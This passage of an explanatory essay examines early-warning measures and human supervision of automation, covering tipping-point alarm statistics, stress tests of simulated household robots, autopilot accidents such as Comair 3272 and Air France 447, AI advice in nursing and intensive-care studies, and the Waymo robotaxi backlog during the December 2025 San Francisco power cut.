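The largest field test also had discouraging results. According to the review *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), Burthe and colleagues applied the method to 126 long-term records of marine and freshwater species. When variance was the warning sign, 9 per cent of the cases were correct warnings, 53 per cent were false alarms and 38 per cent were changes without a warning. These figures add up to 100, so they leave out periods when the method rightly gave no alarm. Only about one alarm in seven was correct, and the method missed four changes in five. Autocorrelation did slightly better, with about one correct alarm in five. The review also cites an analysis of more than 200 studies, which had mixed results. Nearly all the unsuccessful ones had relied solely on signs of critical slowing down.

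Even a far better method would produce mostly false alarms if collapses were rare. Suppose a water authority checks 100 lakes every week for 100 weeks, a total of 10,000 checks. Its alarm goes off in 90 per cent of the weeks that precede a bloom and in 10 per cent of all other weeks.

| Weeks that precede a bloom | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
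| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 990 | 92% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 999 | 99% |

An alarm multiplies the odds of a bloom by nine (90 per cent divided by 10 per cent), whatever the starting odds. If blooms are rare, a bloom remains unlikely even after an alarm. Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few blooms. In the middle row, catching all 100 blooms would lower the share of alarms that are false only from 92 to 91 per cent. If better data cut false alarms by 65 per cent, as data on the surrounding weather did for icy roads, about 350 would remain and one alarm in five would be correct.

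Whether that is good enough depends on how the authority responds to an alarm. At 1 per cent, one alarm in 12 is correct. If each response costs £1,000 and always prevents the bloom, the system is worth running when a bloom costs more than £12,000. Taking a water sample would easily be worthwhile, but closing the lake to swimmers for a month might not be. Proverbio and colleagues make a similar point about hives, where an unreliable alert a month early could still be worth having if it prompts a beekeeper to check for mites. The £12,000 figure also assumes that people keep responding as carefully after repeated false alarms.

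### Stress tests for AI agents

Engineers can test a machine before it enters service, without waiting for natural disturbances. They can raise the stress in steps and record how its performance changes, which the test with the coffee mugs did not do. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) proposes measures for this. An embodied agent is an AI system that acts through a body, such as a household robot. The study tested ten methods of controlling such an agent on 400 simulated household tasks, while changing the robot's surroundings, the objects or the wording of the instructions.

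Its first measure, recovery cost, covers the time from when the agent departs from a normal run until it is back on course. It adds up the extra planning, movement and risk, compared with normal runs at the same stage, and divides the total by the work that remained. The second measure, instability, is the largest change in how erratically the agent behaves, relative to the size of the change in its task or surroundings.

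The third is a curve of the agent's margin against stress, where stress runs from 0 to 1. At each level of stress, the study expresses progress, completion, recovery cost, stability and safety as ratios, where 1 is just acceptable. The margin is the average of the lowest few ratios, minus 1. The stress capacity is the highest stress at which the margin is not negative. Averaging can hide a failure. If the study averages the two lowest ratios and they are 0.7 and 1.4, the margin is +0.05 and the agent passes, even if the 0.7 is for safety. A stricter check on individual runs uses only the lowest ratio.

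| Method | Tasks completed successfully | Recovery cost | Instability | Stress capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 53.0% | 25.0 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Reflexion and CoPAL succeed about equally often, but Reflexion uses nearly five times as much effort to recover, a difference that success rates alone don't show. Low recovery effort is not enough on its own, since ReAct uses the least and fails most of its tasks. Only CoPAL has a higher stress capacity than the baseline, and the difference is within the margin of error.

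The study calls its stress measures "graceful extensibility", but it uses the term more loosely than Woods does. Woods means an agent's ability to find more capacity when it reaches its limit, whereas stress capacity measures where that limit lies, which is closer to robustness. The curve is more informative than the single number, because two agents with a capacity of 0.8 may differ greatly in how steeply their performance falls beyond it.

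The researchers also tried to improve the agents. A change designed to help under high stress raised task completion from 83 to 92 per cent but nearly tripled the recovery cost. Another change, meant to make behaviour more consistent, reduced step-to-step instability by a fifth, but the main instability score stayed almost the same and task completion fell from 90 to 75 per cent.

The study was done entirely in simulation and leaves tests on physical robots to future work. To check whether the results depend on the underlying language model, it used models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stress test also finds only the limits that its stresses reach, as Microsoft learned when its load tests concentrated on the wrong machines. Recovery cost rose as stress increased and the margin shrank, so it might serve as a running measure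 of effort while a robot works. To find out, researchers would have to record it over many hours of operation and count how often it rises before a failure and how often it rises without one following.

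## Automation that compensates silently and hands over late

Even a good measure of effort helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and critics of automation argue that it often does not. In their account, automation corrects a growing disturbance without showing how much effort it is using, so the person supervising it sees a normal situation and has no reason to act. By the time something looks wrong, the automation has little capacity left. The person then has to take over when the system is in its worst state, with little time to understand it and perhaps little recent practice in controlling it by hand. This is called a bumpy transfer of control, a late or abrupt handover that itself disturbs the system.

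Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, observed that autopilots can fail so "gracefully" that nobody notices. A Pan American Boeing 707 cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic lost 30,000 feet this way before its crew regained control. In 1972, an Eastern Air Lines crew near Miami, busy with a faulty landing-gear light, did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and the aircraft descended slowly into the ground.

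In both cases the automation had stopped working. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation can also hide a problem while working properly, because its corrections mask a trend until it is beyond control. Barry Strauch credits her paper with predicting concerns that later led to incidents and accidents. Donald Norman argued in 1990 that the trouble was poor feedback, not too much automation. He noted that a copilot who had to turn the wheel further and further to fly straight would probably tell the captain, while an autopilot would make the same correction without reporting it. Sarter and Woods asked in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* whether such problems came from over-automation or human error, and suggested that they were failures of coordination between crew and machine.

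Any step of the argument can be false in a particular accident, and the remedy depends on which steps hold.

### Comair Flight 3272

On 9 January 1997, a twin-propeller Embraer EMB-120 was descending towards Detroit on autopilot with 29 people on board. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) estimates that ice began to degrade the aircraft's performance four and a half to five minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The ice that formed in wind-tunnel tests under similar conditions was rough, partly translucent and at most about 6 millimetres thick, so the pilots may not have been able to see the ice on their aircraft.

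The aircraft levelled off at 4,000 feet, and a controller told the crew to slow to 150 knots and turn left. Fourteen seconds before the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft had banked 23° to the left and was still rolling, so the autopilot began turning the control wheel to the right. About six seconds later, the bank passed 30°. The speed had dropped below 150 knots, which the captain pointed out, and the pilots were adding power to correct it. When the bank passed 45°, the autopilot disconnected, as designed. In less than two seconds, the wheel swung from 18° right to 19° left and the aircraft rolled from 45° to 140°, nearly upside down. It hit the ground about 15 seconds later, killing everyone on board.

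The autopilot's corrections were barely visible. The wheel was turning right while the aircraft banked left, which should have looked odd, but it had moved no more than 10° until about eight seconds before the autopilot disconnected. The NTSB thought a pilot with a light grip on the wheel would have been more likely to notice. It also concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the growing force and increased their speed or taken other action in time.

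The situation looked normal for most of the five minutes. At the end, the instruments in front of both pilots showed the aircraft banking well past the autopilot's normal limit of about 25°. The pilots were concentrating on the speed, which was also a problem.

The wing, rather than the autopilot, ran out of capacity. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. A clean EMB-120 wing stalls at 18°, and a device called a stick shaker warns the pilots at 10° by shaking the control column. With a thin layer of rough ice and a small ridge, a wing section of this kind can stall at 5° or 6°. At 5°, a gauge calibrated for a clean wing would show 28 per cent of the limit in use, but an iced wing that stalls at 6° would be at 83 per cent. The stick shaker was also calibrated for a clean wing, and the aircraft was already out of control when it activated.

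The handover came at a very bad moment. The pilots moved the controls against the roll within a second of the disconnection, but could not recover. They had practised recovering from extreme attitudes, and the NTSB could not determine whether that or any other such training could have saved them. The accident is therefore poor evidence that pilots lose their skills through lack of practice.

The autopilot is also only part of the explanation. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the FAA's failure to set adequate standards for certifying aircraft in icing, set adequate minimum speeds, and ensure proper use of the aircraft's de-icing procedure. Comair's unclear guidance on speed and the crew's decision to fly slowly in icing conditions with the flaps retracted contributed.

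Comair had already banned autopilot use in icing from large supercooled droplets, because the autopilot might mask changes in the aircraft's handling. But pilots cannot measure droplets from the cockpit, and the droplets that day may not have been large enough for the ban to apply. The NTSB wanted a simpler rule for propeller airliners, requiring pilots to fly by hand whenever they turned on the ice protection.

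A later incident gives this rule some support. The crew of Westair Flight 7233, also an EMB-120, felt the aircraft shudder in icing conditions and disconnected the autopilot themselves. The aircraft rolled from side to side and lost 600 feet, but they regained control. They were already holding the controls when the worst rolling began, whereas Comair's crew had to react to it. But the Westair crew had also turned on the wing de-icing system, so the autopilot was not the only difference. They had spent about three and a half minutes below their target speed before taking over, which suggests that a crew can overlook a large change in speed and still notice a shudder.

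### Air France Flight 447

A transfer of control can be bumpy even without hidden compensation. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected.

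The automation still had capacity when it disconnected. The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet in light turbulence, and its engines and control surfaces worked throughout. The airspeed displays were wrong for about a minute at most. The standard procedure was to set a suitable pitch and thrust if necessary, but the copilot who was flying raised the nose to 11° within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft was soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and it hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

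A gauge of the autopilot's effort would probably have shown nothing unusual before the disconnection. A clear message that the airspeeds disagreed would have been more useful, but none appeared on the crew's central display. The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped during the stall because the computers rejected measurements of the wing's angle when the measured speed was below 60 knots. When the copilot later correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again.

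This accident is much better evidence of a lack of practice. The BEA found that the copilots had no in-flight training in flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. In the previous six months, the copilot at the controls had flown 368 hours but made only 16 landings. An internal Air France safety review had found that some long-haul pilots had poor flying skills. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation* describes a related problem called automation dependency, in which pilots are fully confident of controlling the aircraft only when they use all its automation. This makes them reluctant to switch any of it off, so they get less practice.

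The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but by then the aircraft was in a deep stall. The copilots' main difficulty was a sudden change they did not understand. Automation that held a safe pitch and thrust while the crew worked out what was wrong might have helped more than an earlier handover, if it could do so without reliable airspeed readings.

### Eighteen incidents and accidents

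Two accidents cannot show how common these patterns are. Rayo et al. (2025) re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents using what they call automation-centred process tracing. They examined how mismatches between the actual situation and the roles of people and machines developed and were resolved. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises their findings.

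Two findings closely match the argument. An automated system that compensates for another system's misbehaviour can put an aircraft into an unusual state that is harder for the crew to recover from. Crews who struggle to manage and change which systems are in control can end up with "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control".

The other findings describe different problems. Automation can counteract or overrule a crew's attempts to fix a worsening situation. Connections between systems can spread a failure and make supposedly independent backups fail together. Complex automation is harder to diagnose, especially when a crew faces too many alerts. Misbehaving automation can speed up events, leaving the crew less time to diagnose the problem.

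Systems designed to deal with failures can also fail, as in an older accident described by Wiener and Curry. A small Swift Aire airliner had a device that detected a loss of engine power after take-off and turned the propeller's blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag. It was meant to prevent pilots from shutting down the wrong engine. A broken hose triggered the device on the right engine, which was healthy. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was also healthy, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

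The findings of Rayo et al. are useful as a design checklist. They do not measure risk, because they describe what automation can do and Woods does not report how many of the eighteen cases showed each pattern. All the cases were abnormal events, so the sample excludes flights on which automation quietly corrected a disturbance until it went away. The study's title mentions help as well as hindrance, but all six main findings are about hindrance.

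### An experiment on when to take over

Eraslan and colleagues tested how the timing of a handover affects the result. Most of their fifteen subjects were university students, and one was an airline pilot with 2,600 flying hours. Each sat at a laptop with a joystick while a simple autopilot kept a ball, representing the aircraft's nose, inside a circle that moved up and down the screen. Then a severe fault made the simulated aircraft respond 0.2 seconds late, and only about a fifth as strongly to slow control movements. A sound signaled the subject to take over for the rest of the three-minute run.

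Subjects heard the alert immediately, after 5.5 seconds, or at a time based on the remaining capacity of the controls. The third timing came from a formula that compared the current rate of change in remaining capacity to the average rate in normal flight. The alert sounded when the smoothed difference reached three standard deviations, which took 1.1 seconds.

The table shows averages for the severe fault. Handover disturbance is the increase in tracking error from the ten seconds before the fault to the ten seconds after it. The last two columns cover the rest of the run.

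| Alert | Time from fault to takeover | Handover disturbance | Tracking error | Remaining capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.0 seconds | 82 | 354 | 6.80 |
| Timed by capacity | 2.1 seconds | 26 | 348 | 7.06 |
| Late | 6.6 seconds | 216 | 383 | 6.84 |
| None (autopilot only) | – | – | 478 | 8.92 |

The late alert produced about eight times as much disturbance as the alert timed by capacity. But the ten seconds measured began at the fault, and the struggling autopilot was still in control for about two-thirds of them. The figure therefore shows that waiting increased the disturbance, but it is weaker evidence of how smoothly the subjects took over.

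The difference between 82 and 26 is more surprising, because the subjects took over only about a second apart. Eraslan and colleagues suggest that people may not need to take over the instant a fault occurs. But any benefit was brief. Tracking error over the rest of the run differed by only 6, well within the standard errors of about 15.

A test of a milder fault, with only three subjects, showed no clear difference between the alert timings. The disturbance was 209 with an immediate alert, 203 with one timed by capacity and 196 with a late one. In the late condition, the subjects took control 11.1 seconds after the fault, when the ten-second measurement had ended. The 196 therefore reflects only the autopilot's error, and the comparison could not have shown whether a late handover was bumpy.

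The autopilot working alone kept the most capacity in reserve but had the worst tracking error, because it didn't use the controls effectively enough to deal with the fault. Someone watching only a gauge of remaining capacity might have thought it was doing well, so operators also need to see how well the automation is meeting its goal.

Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for real cockpits. The sound alerted subjects to the problem, so they did not have to notice it themselves, and they responded in about a second. In van den Eijkel's simulator study, airline pilots needed about 20 seconds to notice a gradual loss of engine power. The alert also depended on how fast capacity was changing. Like the alarm for a rapid drop in a bleeding patient's reserve, it might never go off if the problem grew slowly, as the ice on the Comair flight did for several minutes.

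### The benefits of quiet automation

Automation has accompanied large gains in safety. Although Wiener and Curry warn about automation, they report that crashes into terrain fell dramatically after the United States began requiring ground-proximity warning systems in 1974. They judged the system very favourably, even though pilots complained about false alarms. Sarter and Woods also acknowledge that cockpit automation has improved safety in some ways, despite its drawbacks.

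Some corrections are also beyond human ability. Many jets have a yaw damper, which moves the rudder to stop the aircraft from swinging from side to side. Stopping the swing usually takes faster corrections than a pilot can make. The crew would learn nothing useful from a report of each correction, and the aircraft would be harder to fly if they had to take over the task.

In an MIT thesis, Perez Gago (2025) analysed official investigation reports from 2000 to 2024 and found that crews of newer-generation aircraft responded appropriately to system failures more often. This is a correlation, and newer aircraft may differ in other ways, such as how their crews were trained. The exceptions, which support the critics, were failures of instruments and automatic flight systems, where responses were poor, as they had been in a 1990s study. Crews responded better to hydraulic and electrical failures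 when they received an alert message, but a message made little difference when the automatic flight system failed. A message may be enough when a pump stops working, but a crew facing an autopilot problem also has to understand what the autopilot is set to do.

Handing over earlier has its own risks. Suppose 1,000 disturbances each use up half of an autopilot's capacity, and only two go on to exhaust it. If one early handover in 200 leads to a serious error by the crew, handing over every time would cause five serious errors and prevent at most two. A warning that leaves the autopilot in control may be better, because the crew can prepare without taking over.

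### Effort displays and early warnings

Designers can start by showing what the automation is doing. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues that pilots need to know the automation's targets, its limits in reaching them, whether it is approaching an operational boundary, and how to intervene. They also need to know whether its data are valid, the information that would have mattered most on the Air France flight.

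An effort display should include the trend. If an autopilot has been using a steady 40 per cent of its range for ten minutes, the crew can probably carry on, but if that figure is rising by 10 percentage points every ten seconds, the autopilot will reach its limit in a minute. Dividing the remaining capacity by the rate of change gives an estimate of the time left, though it will be wrong if the disturbance speeds up or the limit moves. On the Comair flight, the display would also have needed to allow for ice on the wings.

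A constant display competes for pilots' attention. Wiener and Curry counted 455 warnings and caution alerts on the Boeing 747 and 418 on the DC-10, and reported that many in the industry thought pilots could not process any more. They also observed that pilots often concentrate on one task and neglect others, such as monitoring airspeed during a difficult manoeuvre. On China Airlines Flight 006, the captain missed a control wheel turning directly in front of him, so another gauge might not have helped. A better display would probably be unobtrusive in normal flight and draw attention when the automation's effort is unusually high or rising quickly.

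Pilots can also sense how hard the autopilot is working by feeling the controls, which leaves their eyes free, but this depends on the design of the aircraft. The sidesticks on an Airbus A330 do not move while the autopilot is flying, so a pilot holding one could not feel the autopilot's corrections.

An early warning does not always require measuring effort. After the Comair crash, the NTSB recommended an audible alert whenever an aircraft on autopilot banks or pitches further than the autopilot is designed to command. On that flight, the alert would have sounded at least eight seconds before the autopilot disconnected. Simulator tests indicated that until almost the moment of disconnection, the pilots could have prevented the loss of control by reducing the wing's angle to the air. The alert would therefore have given them a reasonable chance to do so, even though no instrument had detected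 the ice.

Designers can also adjust warnings when a limit changes. The ATR 42 and ATR 72, two other propeller airliners, lower the stall-warning angle from 12.5° to 7.5° when the crew turns on the anti-icing system. The lower setting warns the crew earlier, but only if they have recognised that they need ice protection.

More sensitive warnings usually produce more false alarms, which can be dangerous. Wiener and Curry describe a Texas International DC-9 whose stall warning went off for no reason during take-off from Denver. Both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on earlier take-offs, but they could not safely assume that this was another one. They abandoned the take-off, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, injuring some passengers.

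### Advising the automation and relaxing its goals

A person can help automation without taking over. Eraslan and colleagues had ten of their subjects advise an autopilot flying a simulated F-16 fighter. Two successive faults reduced the effect of the control surfaces to 20 and then 15 per cent of normal. The screen showed the remaining capacity, how closely the aircraft was following its target, and how far the autopilot had relaxed that target.

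Subjects used a lever to set how strongly the autopilot held back as it neared its limits, on a scale from 1 to 20. At a setting of 1, the autopilot applied half of any correction beyond a threshold, and at 9 only a tenth. Higher settings preserved more capacity but let the aircraft drift further from its original target.

With the subjects' settings, altitude error after the first fault grew about a twentieth as much as it did with a similar autopilot that had a fixed setting of 50. The autopilot also relaxed its target about a fourteenth as much and kept more capacity in reserve. Giving it an estimate of the fault's severity improved the results further.

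This is only modest evidence that people make good advisers. The fixed setting was far outside the range subjects could choose from, and a fixed setting of 10 might have done as well as they did. During training, the researchers told subjects the best setting for each single fault, and in the test the computer used a sound and a coloured line to show them each fault and its estimated severity, so a programmer could have put much of their advice in a table. People would be more valuable for faults not in the table, but the experiment did not test this.

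Relaxing the goal might have helped the Comair crew. To hold 4,000 feet as the aircraft slowed, the autopilot increased the wing's angle to the air, which used up the little margin the ice had left. Giving up some altitude would have let the pilots reduce that angle. They could also have asked the controller for a higher speed. Either change might have affected the spacing from other aircraft, so an autopilot that relaxes its own goals needs to alert the crew, who may need to tell the controller.

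After the accident, the FAA set a minimum speed of 160 knots for the EMB-120 in icing, and Comair chose 170. The NTSB considered 160 too low because Flight 3272 had begun to lose control at about 156. But it also warned that airlines might raise the minimum speed too far without proper tests. Flying faster can increase the risk that ice on the tail will make it stall.

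## People supervising AI: misleading advice and surges in requests for help

The crews of China Airlines Flight 006 and Comair Flight 3272 focused mostly on their airspeed in their last minutes of normal flight. Attention is a reserve, like hospital beds or fire crews, because each person has a limited amount of it at any moment. Misleading advice from an AI system can direct a supervisor's attention to the wrong thing, and simultaneous requests for help from hundreds of AI-controlled machines can use it up.

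### Nurses and a misleading prediction

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested how AI predictions affect nurses' judgement, in an experiment described in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses played the part of someone monitoring patients remotely. For each of ten patients, they rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient would soon need emergency care. They always saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI estimate of the chance of an emergency, AI annotations pointing out relevant data, both, or neither.

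Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. Accurate AI predictions improved performance by 50 to 60 per cent. When the prediction was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100 per cent. The university does not define this figure, but a fall that large suggests the score can drop below zero, as it would if participants worried more about stable patients than about those in danger.

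The annotations hardly helped, even when the data they pointed to did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo says "swept everything else away". This suggests that explaining an AI system's advice may not protect people from its mistakes.

A hospital could easily overlook the harm from misleading predictions, because average performance can still rise. Suppose a system raises performance by 55 per cent when its prediction is good and lowers it by 100 per cent when its prediction is misleading. If one prediction in 20 is misleading, the average gain is 0.95 × 55 − 0.05 × 100, or about 47 per cent. The average turns negative only when more than about 35 per cent of predictions are misleading. But the patients with misleading predictions get worse care than they would have had without AI. They may also all arrive in the same month, since a change in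 a hospital's patients or records can make a model wrong about many people at once.

Morey and colleagues therefore want hospitals to test people and AI together before relying on them, on cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly. Their experiment has limits. Most participants were undergraduates rating patients they could not examine, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether experience protects against bad advice. The researchers also deliberately included poor predictions, so the results don't measure how often a real system would mislead its users.

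### Doctors who decided first

Experienced doctors did better in a simulated intensive care ward in London. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked 38 intensive care physicians to treat six patients with sepsis, each represented by a mannequin. The physicians examined each patient and chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed doses that the researchers had written but presented as an AI system's recommendations, along with four kinds of explanation. For two of the six patients, these doses were dangerously high or low. The physicians chose their doses again and were asked whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its doses automatically.

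The physicians stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. They either stopped or asked for a senior colleague's opinion on 92 per cent of the unsafe ones. In half of the unsafe cases, a researcher playing the nurse then argued up to three times for following the AI, and two physicians, both junior, gave in.

Explanations again seemed to matter little. Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half of the physicians, recorded 37 per cent more glances at the AI screen after unsafe advice, but no significant increase in glances at the explanations. The physicians also looked no more often at the patient's chart or monitor. They seem to have recognised the bad doses without investigating what was wrong with them.

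A doctor can stop a recommendation and still be influenced by it. On average, physicians changed their own vasopressor dose by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice, but they changed their fluid dose half as much after unsafe advice as after safe advice. Festor and colleagues also measured how far each physician moved from their first choice towards the AI's, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice.

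Several features of the simulation probably made bad advice easier to resist than it was in Ohio. The physicians were specialists under no time pressure, the errors were extreme, and the researchers asked them directly whether they would stop the AI. The physicians had also committed to a dose before they saw the AI's. A hospital could easily do the same by having staff record a judgement before they see the AI's prediction, although this would take up some of the time that the AI was supposed to save.

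A third of the recommendations were unsafe, far more than a hospital would tolerate. If only 10 in 1,000 were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about eight of the unsafe recommendations and 287 of the safe ones. Since nearly all their objections would be to safe advice, they might well start objecting less.

### A warning system that saved lives

Unlike the two experiments above, a year-long trial of an AI tool called CONCERN involved real patients, and its results were very good. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the tool looks for signs of worry in nurses' records. A nurse who thinks a patient looks paler or less alert tends to check on that patient more often and at different times, sometimes well before the vital signs change. CONCERN uses these patterns to give the whole care team a risk score that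 is updated every hour.

The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays in 74 clinical units of two health systems, and about half of the stays involved the tool, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*. The trial was cluster-randomised, so researchers assigned whole groups of patients, not individuals, to have the tool or go without it. With the tool, the risk of death was 35.6 per cent lower, the average stay was 11.2 per cent shorter and the risk of sepsis was 7.5 per cent lower. These are relative changes, so a ward that would have lost 20 patients in every 1,000 would lose about 13 with the tool. Randomising by group gives far fewer independent comparisons than there are patients, but the trial is still much stronger evidence about patients' outcomes than any simulation.

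The trial's published plan, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed fewer unexpected transfers to intensive care among its aims, but patients monitored by CONCERN were about 25 per cent more likely to be transferred, probably because staff moved sick patients while there was still time to help them. If so, the benefit depends on having intensive care beds, and a hospital whose unit is always full might gain much less.

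The trial is consistent with the Ohio experiment because it measured the average effect over a year, which can be excellent even if some predictions do harm. People also use the two systems differently. A high CONCERN score prompts somebody to check on the patient, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit. The Ohio participants had no patient to visit and had to weigh the prediction against their own reading of the data.

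CONCERN also brings a nurse's suspicion, which might have stayed in the notes, to doctors who can act on it. This dependence on nurses' attention could become a weakness on an understaffed ward. Nurses who have no time for extra checks leave fewer signs of worry, so a patient's score might stay low. Researchers could test this by comparing the tool's accuracy on well-staffed and short-staffed shifts.

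### Staffing for requests that arrive together

The nurses and doctors in these studies judged one patient at a time. Someone who supervises a fleet of driverless vehicles has to divide their attention among many, and usually attends to a vehicle only when it sends a request for help.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 vehicles, and each needs two minutes of human help every two hours. The average number of busy operators is

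1,000 × 2/120 ≈ 17.

If the requests are independent, the number varies only modestly around this average. A company with 30 operators on duty would have more requests than operators only about 0.1% of the time, so 30 looks like more than enough.

Then one event, such as a storm or a power cut, makes every vehicle ask for help every five minutes. The company now needs 1,000 × 2/5 = 400 operators. Its 30 operators can answer 15 requests a minute, so each vehicle gets an answer about once every 67 minutes. It spends three of those minutes driving, two being helped and about 62 waiting. More than 90 per cent of the vehicles would be stopped within ten minutes. Unlike a web service flooded with retries, the queue then stops growing, because a vehicle that is already waiting does not ask again, but the waiting vehicles may be in the road.

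Even a local event can cause this. If it affects only 100 of the vehicles, they need 40 operators and the other 900 still need 15, for a total of 55. A company that pools its operators across cities can assign more of them to the affected city, but vehicles in other cities then wait longer too.

The figure of 17 operators is a sound average, but adding a margin for random variation does not make it suitable for planning for events that affect many vehicles at once. Even in a mild event, the steep rise in queueing delay near full utilisation makes the problem worse.

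### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a robotaxi company, had hundreds of driverless cars in the area. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The agents advise the cars but do not drive them. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for answers.

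Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account. Signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began recalling some cars because its depots had lost power. Requests for help rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which the car could not proceed without help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the other cases.

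The figure of more than 1,500 is the number of stops, and many cars stopped more than once, although city officials and journalists often described it as the number of stalled robotaxis. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

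The power cut that left Waymo's cars stuck also overwhelmed the telephone line that the company provides to help emergency services deal with stuck cars. City dispatchers called the line 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

Unless Waymo had far fewer agents on duty in December than in February, a shortage of agents can't be the whole explanation. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the number on duty worldwide in February 2026 as about 70, for 3,000 cars. The company wrote in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that an exchange with a car typically lasts seconds. If each took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 8,400 requests an hour, which is more than the number of dark signals the cars crossed all day. Agents may have needed much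 longer to judge a dark, jammed junction, or the cars may have requested help repeatedly. Waymo also assigns each request to an agent certified to handle that type, so many of those on duty may have been unable to help.

Soon after the power cut, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral well beyond what a shortage of agents would cause. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If an agent helps the second car in a line before the first, neither moves. A queue that treats every car as independent can't account for this, for much the same reason that the staffing calculation fails.

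Waymo also reacted late. Traffic signals had been dark for about five hours before the surge, which was enough time to call in more agents or bring cars back. The company then kept its service running for almost another hour. According to The Voice of San Francisco, its representatives told city supervisors that the power company's estimates for restoring electricity had been too optimistic and that Waymo wanted passengers to finish their trips. Those reasons are understandable, but Waymo, like a fire commander, had to call for help before it was sure it would need it.

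### What changed afterwards

Waymo introduced confirmation requests when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars the context to cross dark signals with fewer requests. An internal alert also goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that managers can respond sooner. The alert measures effort, and it could have given useful warning in December while the cars were still moving.

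The company told the city that it had also improved its emergency staffing, given its telephone dispatchers more training and created a triage system to handle the most urgent problems first. It would not say how many staff it could add in a surge. From 1 July 2026, a state law required robotaxi companies to connect emergency services to a human within 30 seconds. Meeting that standard would require a large improvement, because the company's line had kept a dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes.

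Outside experts wanted more than this. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake, and Missy Cummings of George Mason University said backup remote operations should be required (*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). An earthquake would be a harder test because it could also damage the mobile networks, and as Smith points out, a car that cannot communicate gets no remote help, however many agents are available.

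Later incidents had different causes. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that idling Waymo cars ran out of charge during holiday gridlock in July 2026 and blocked traffic for hours. *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that several cars stalled in November when heavy rain flooded some of the city's streets. Neither report shows that remote agents were overloaded, so these incidents are not a repeat of December. But they show that new disturbances can affect many cars in a fleet at once, and a system for marking blackouts would not help with a flood or an empty battery.

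### Alarm floods

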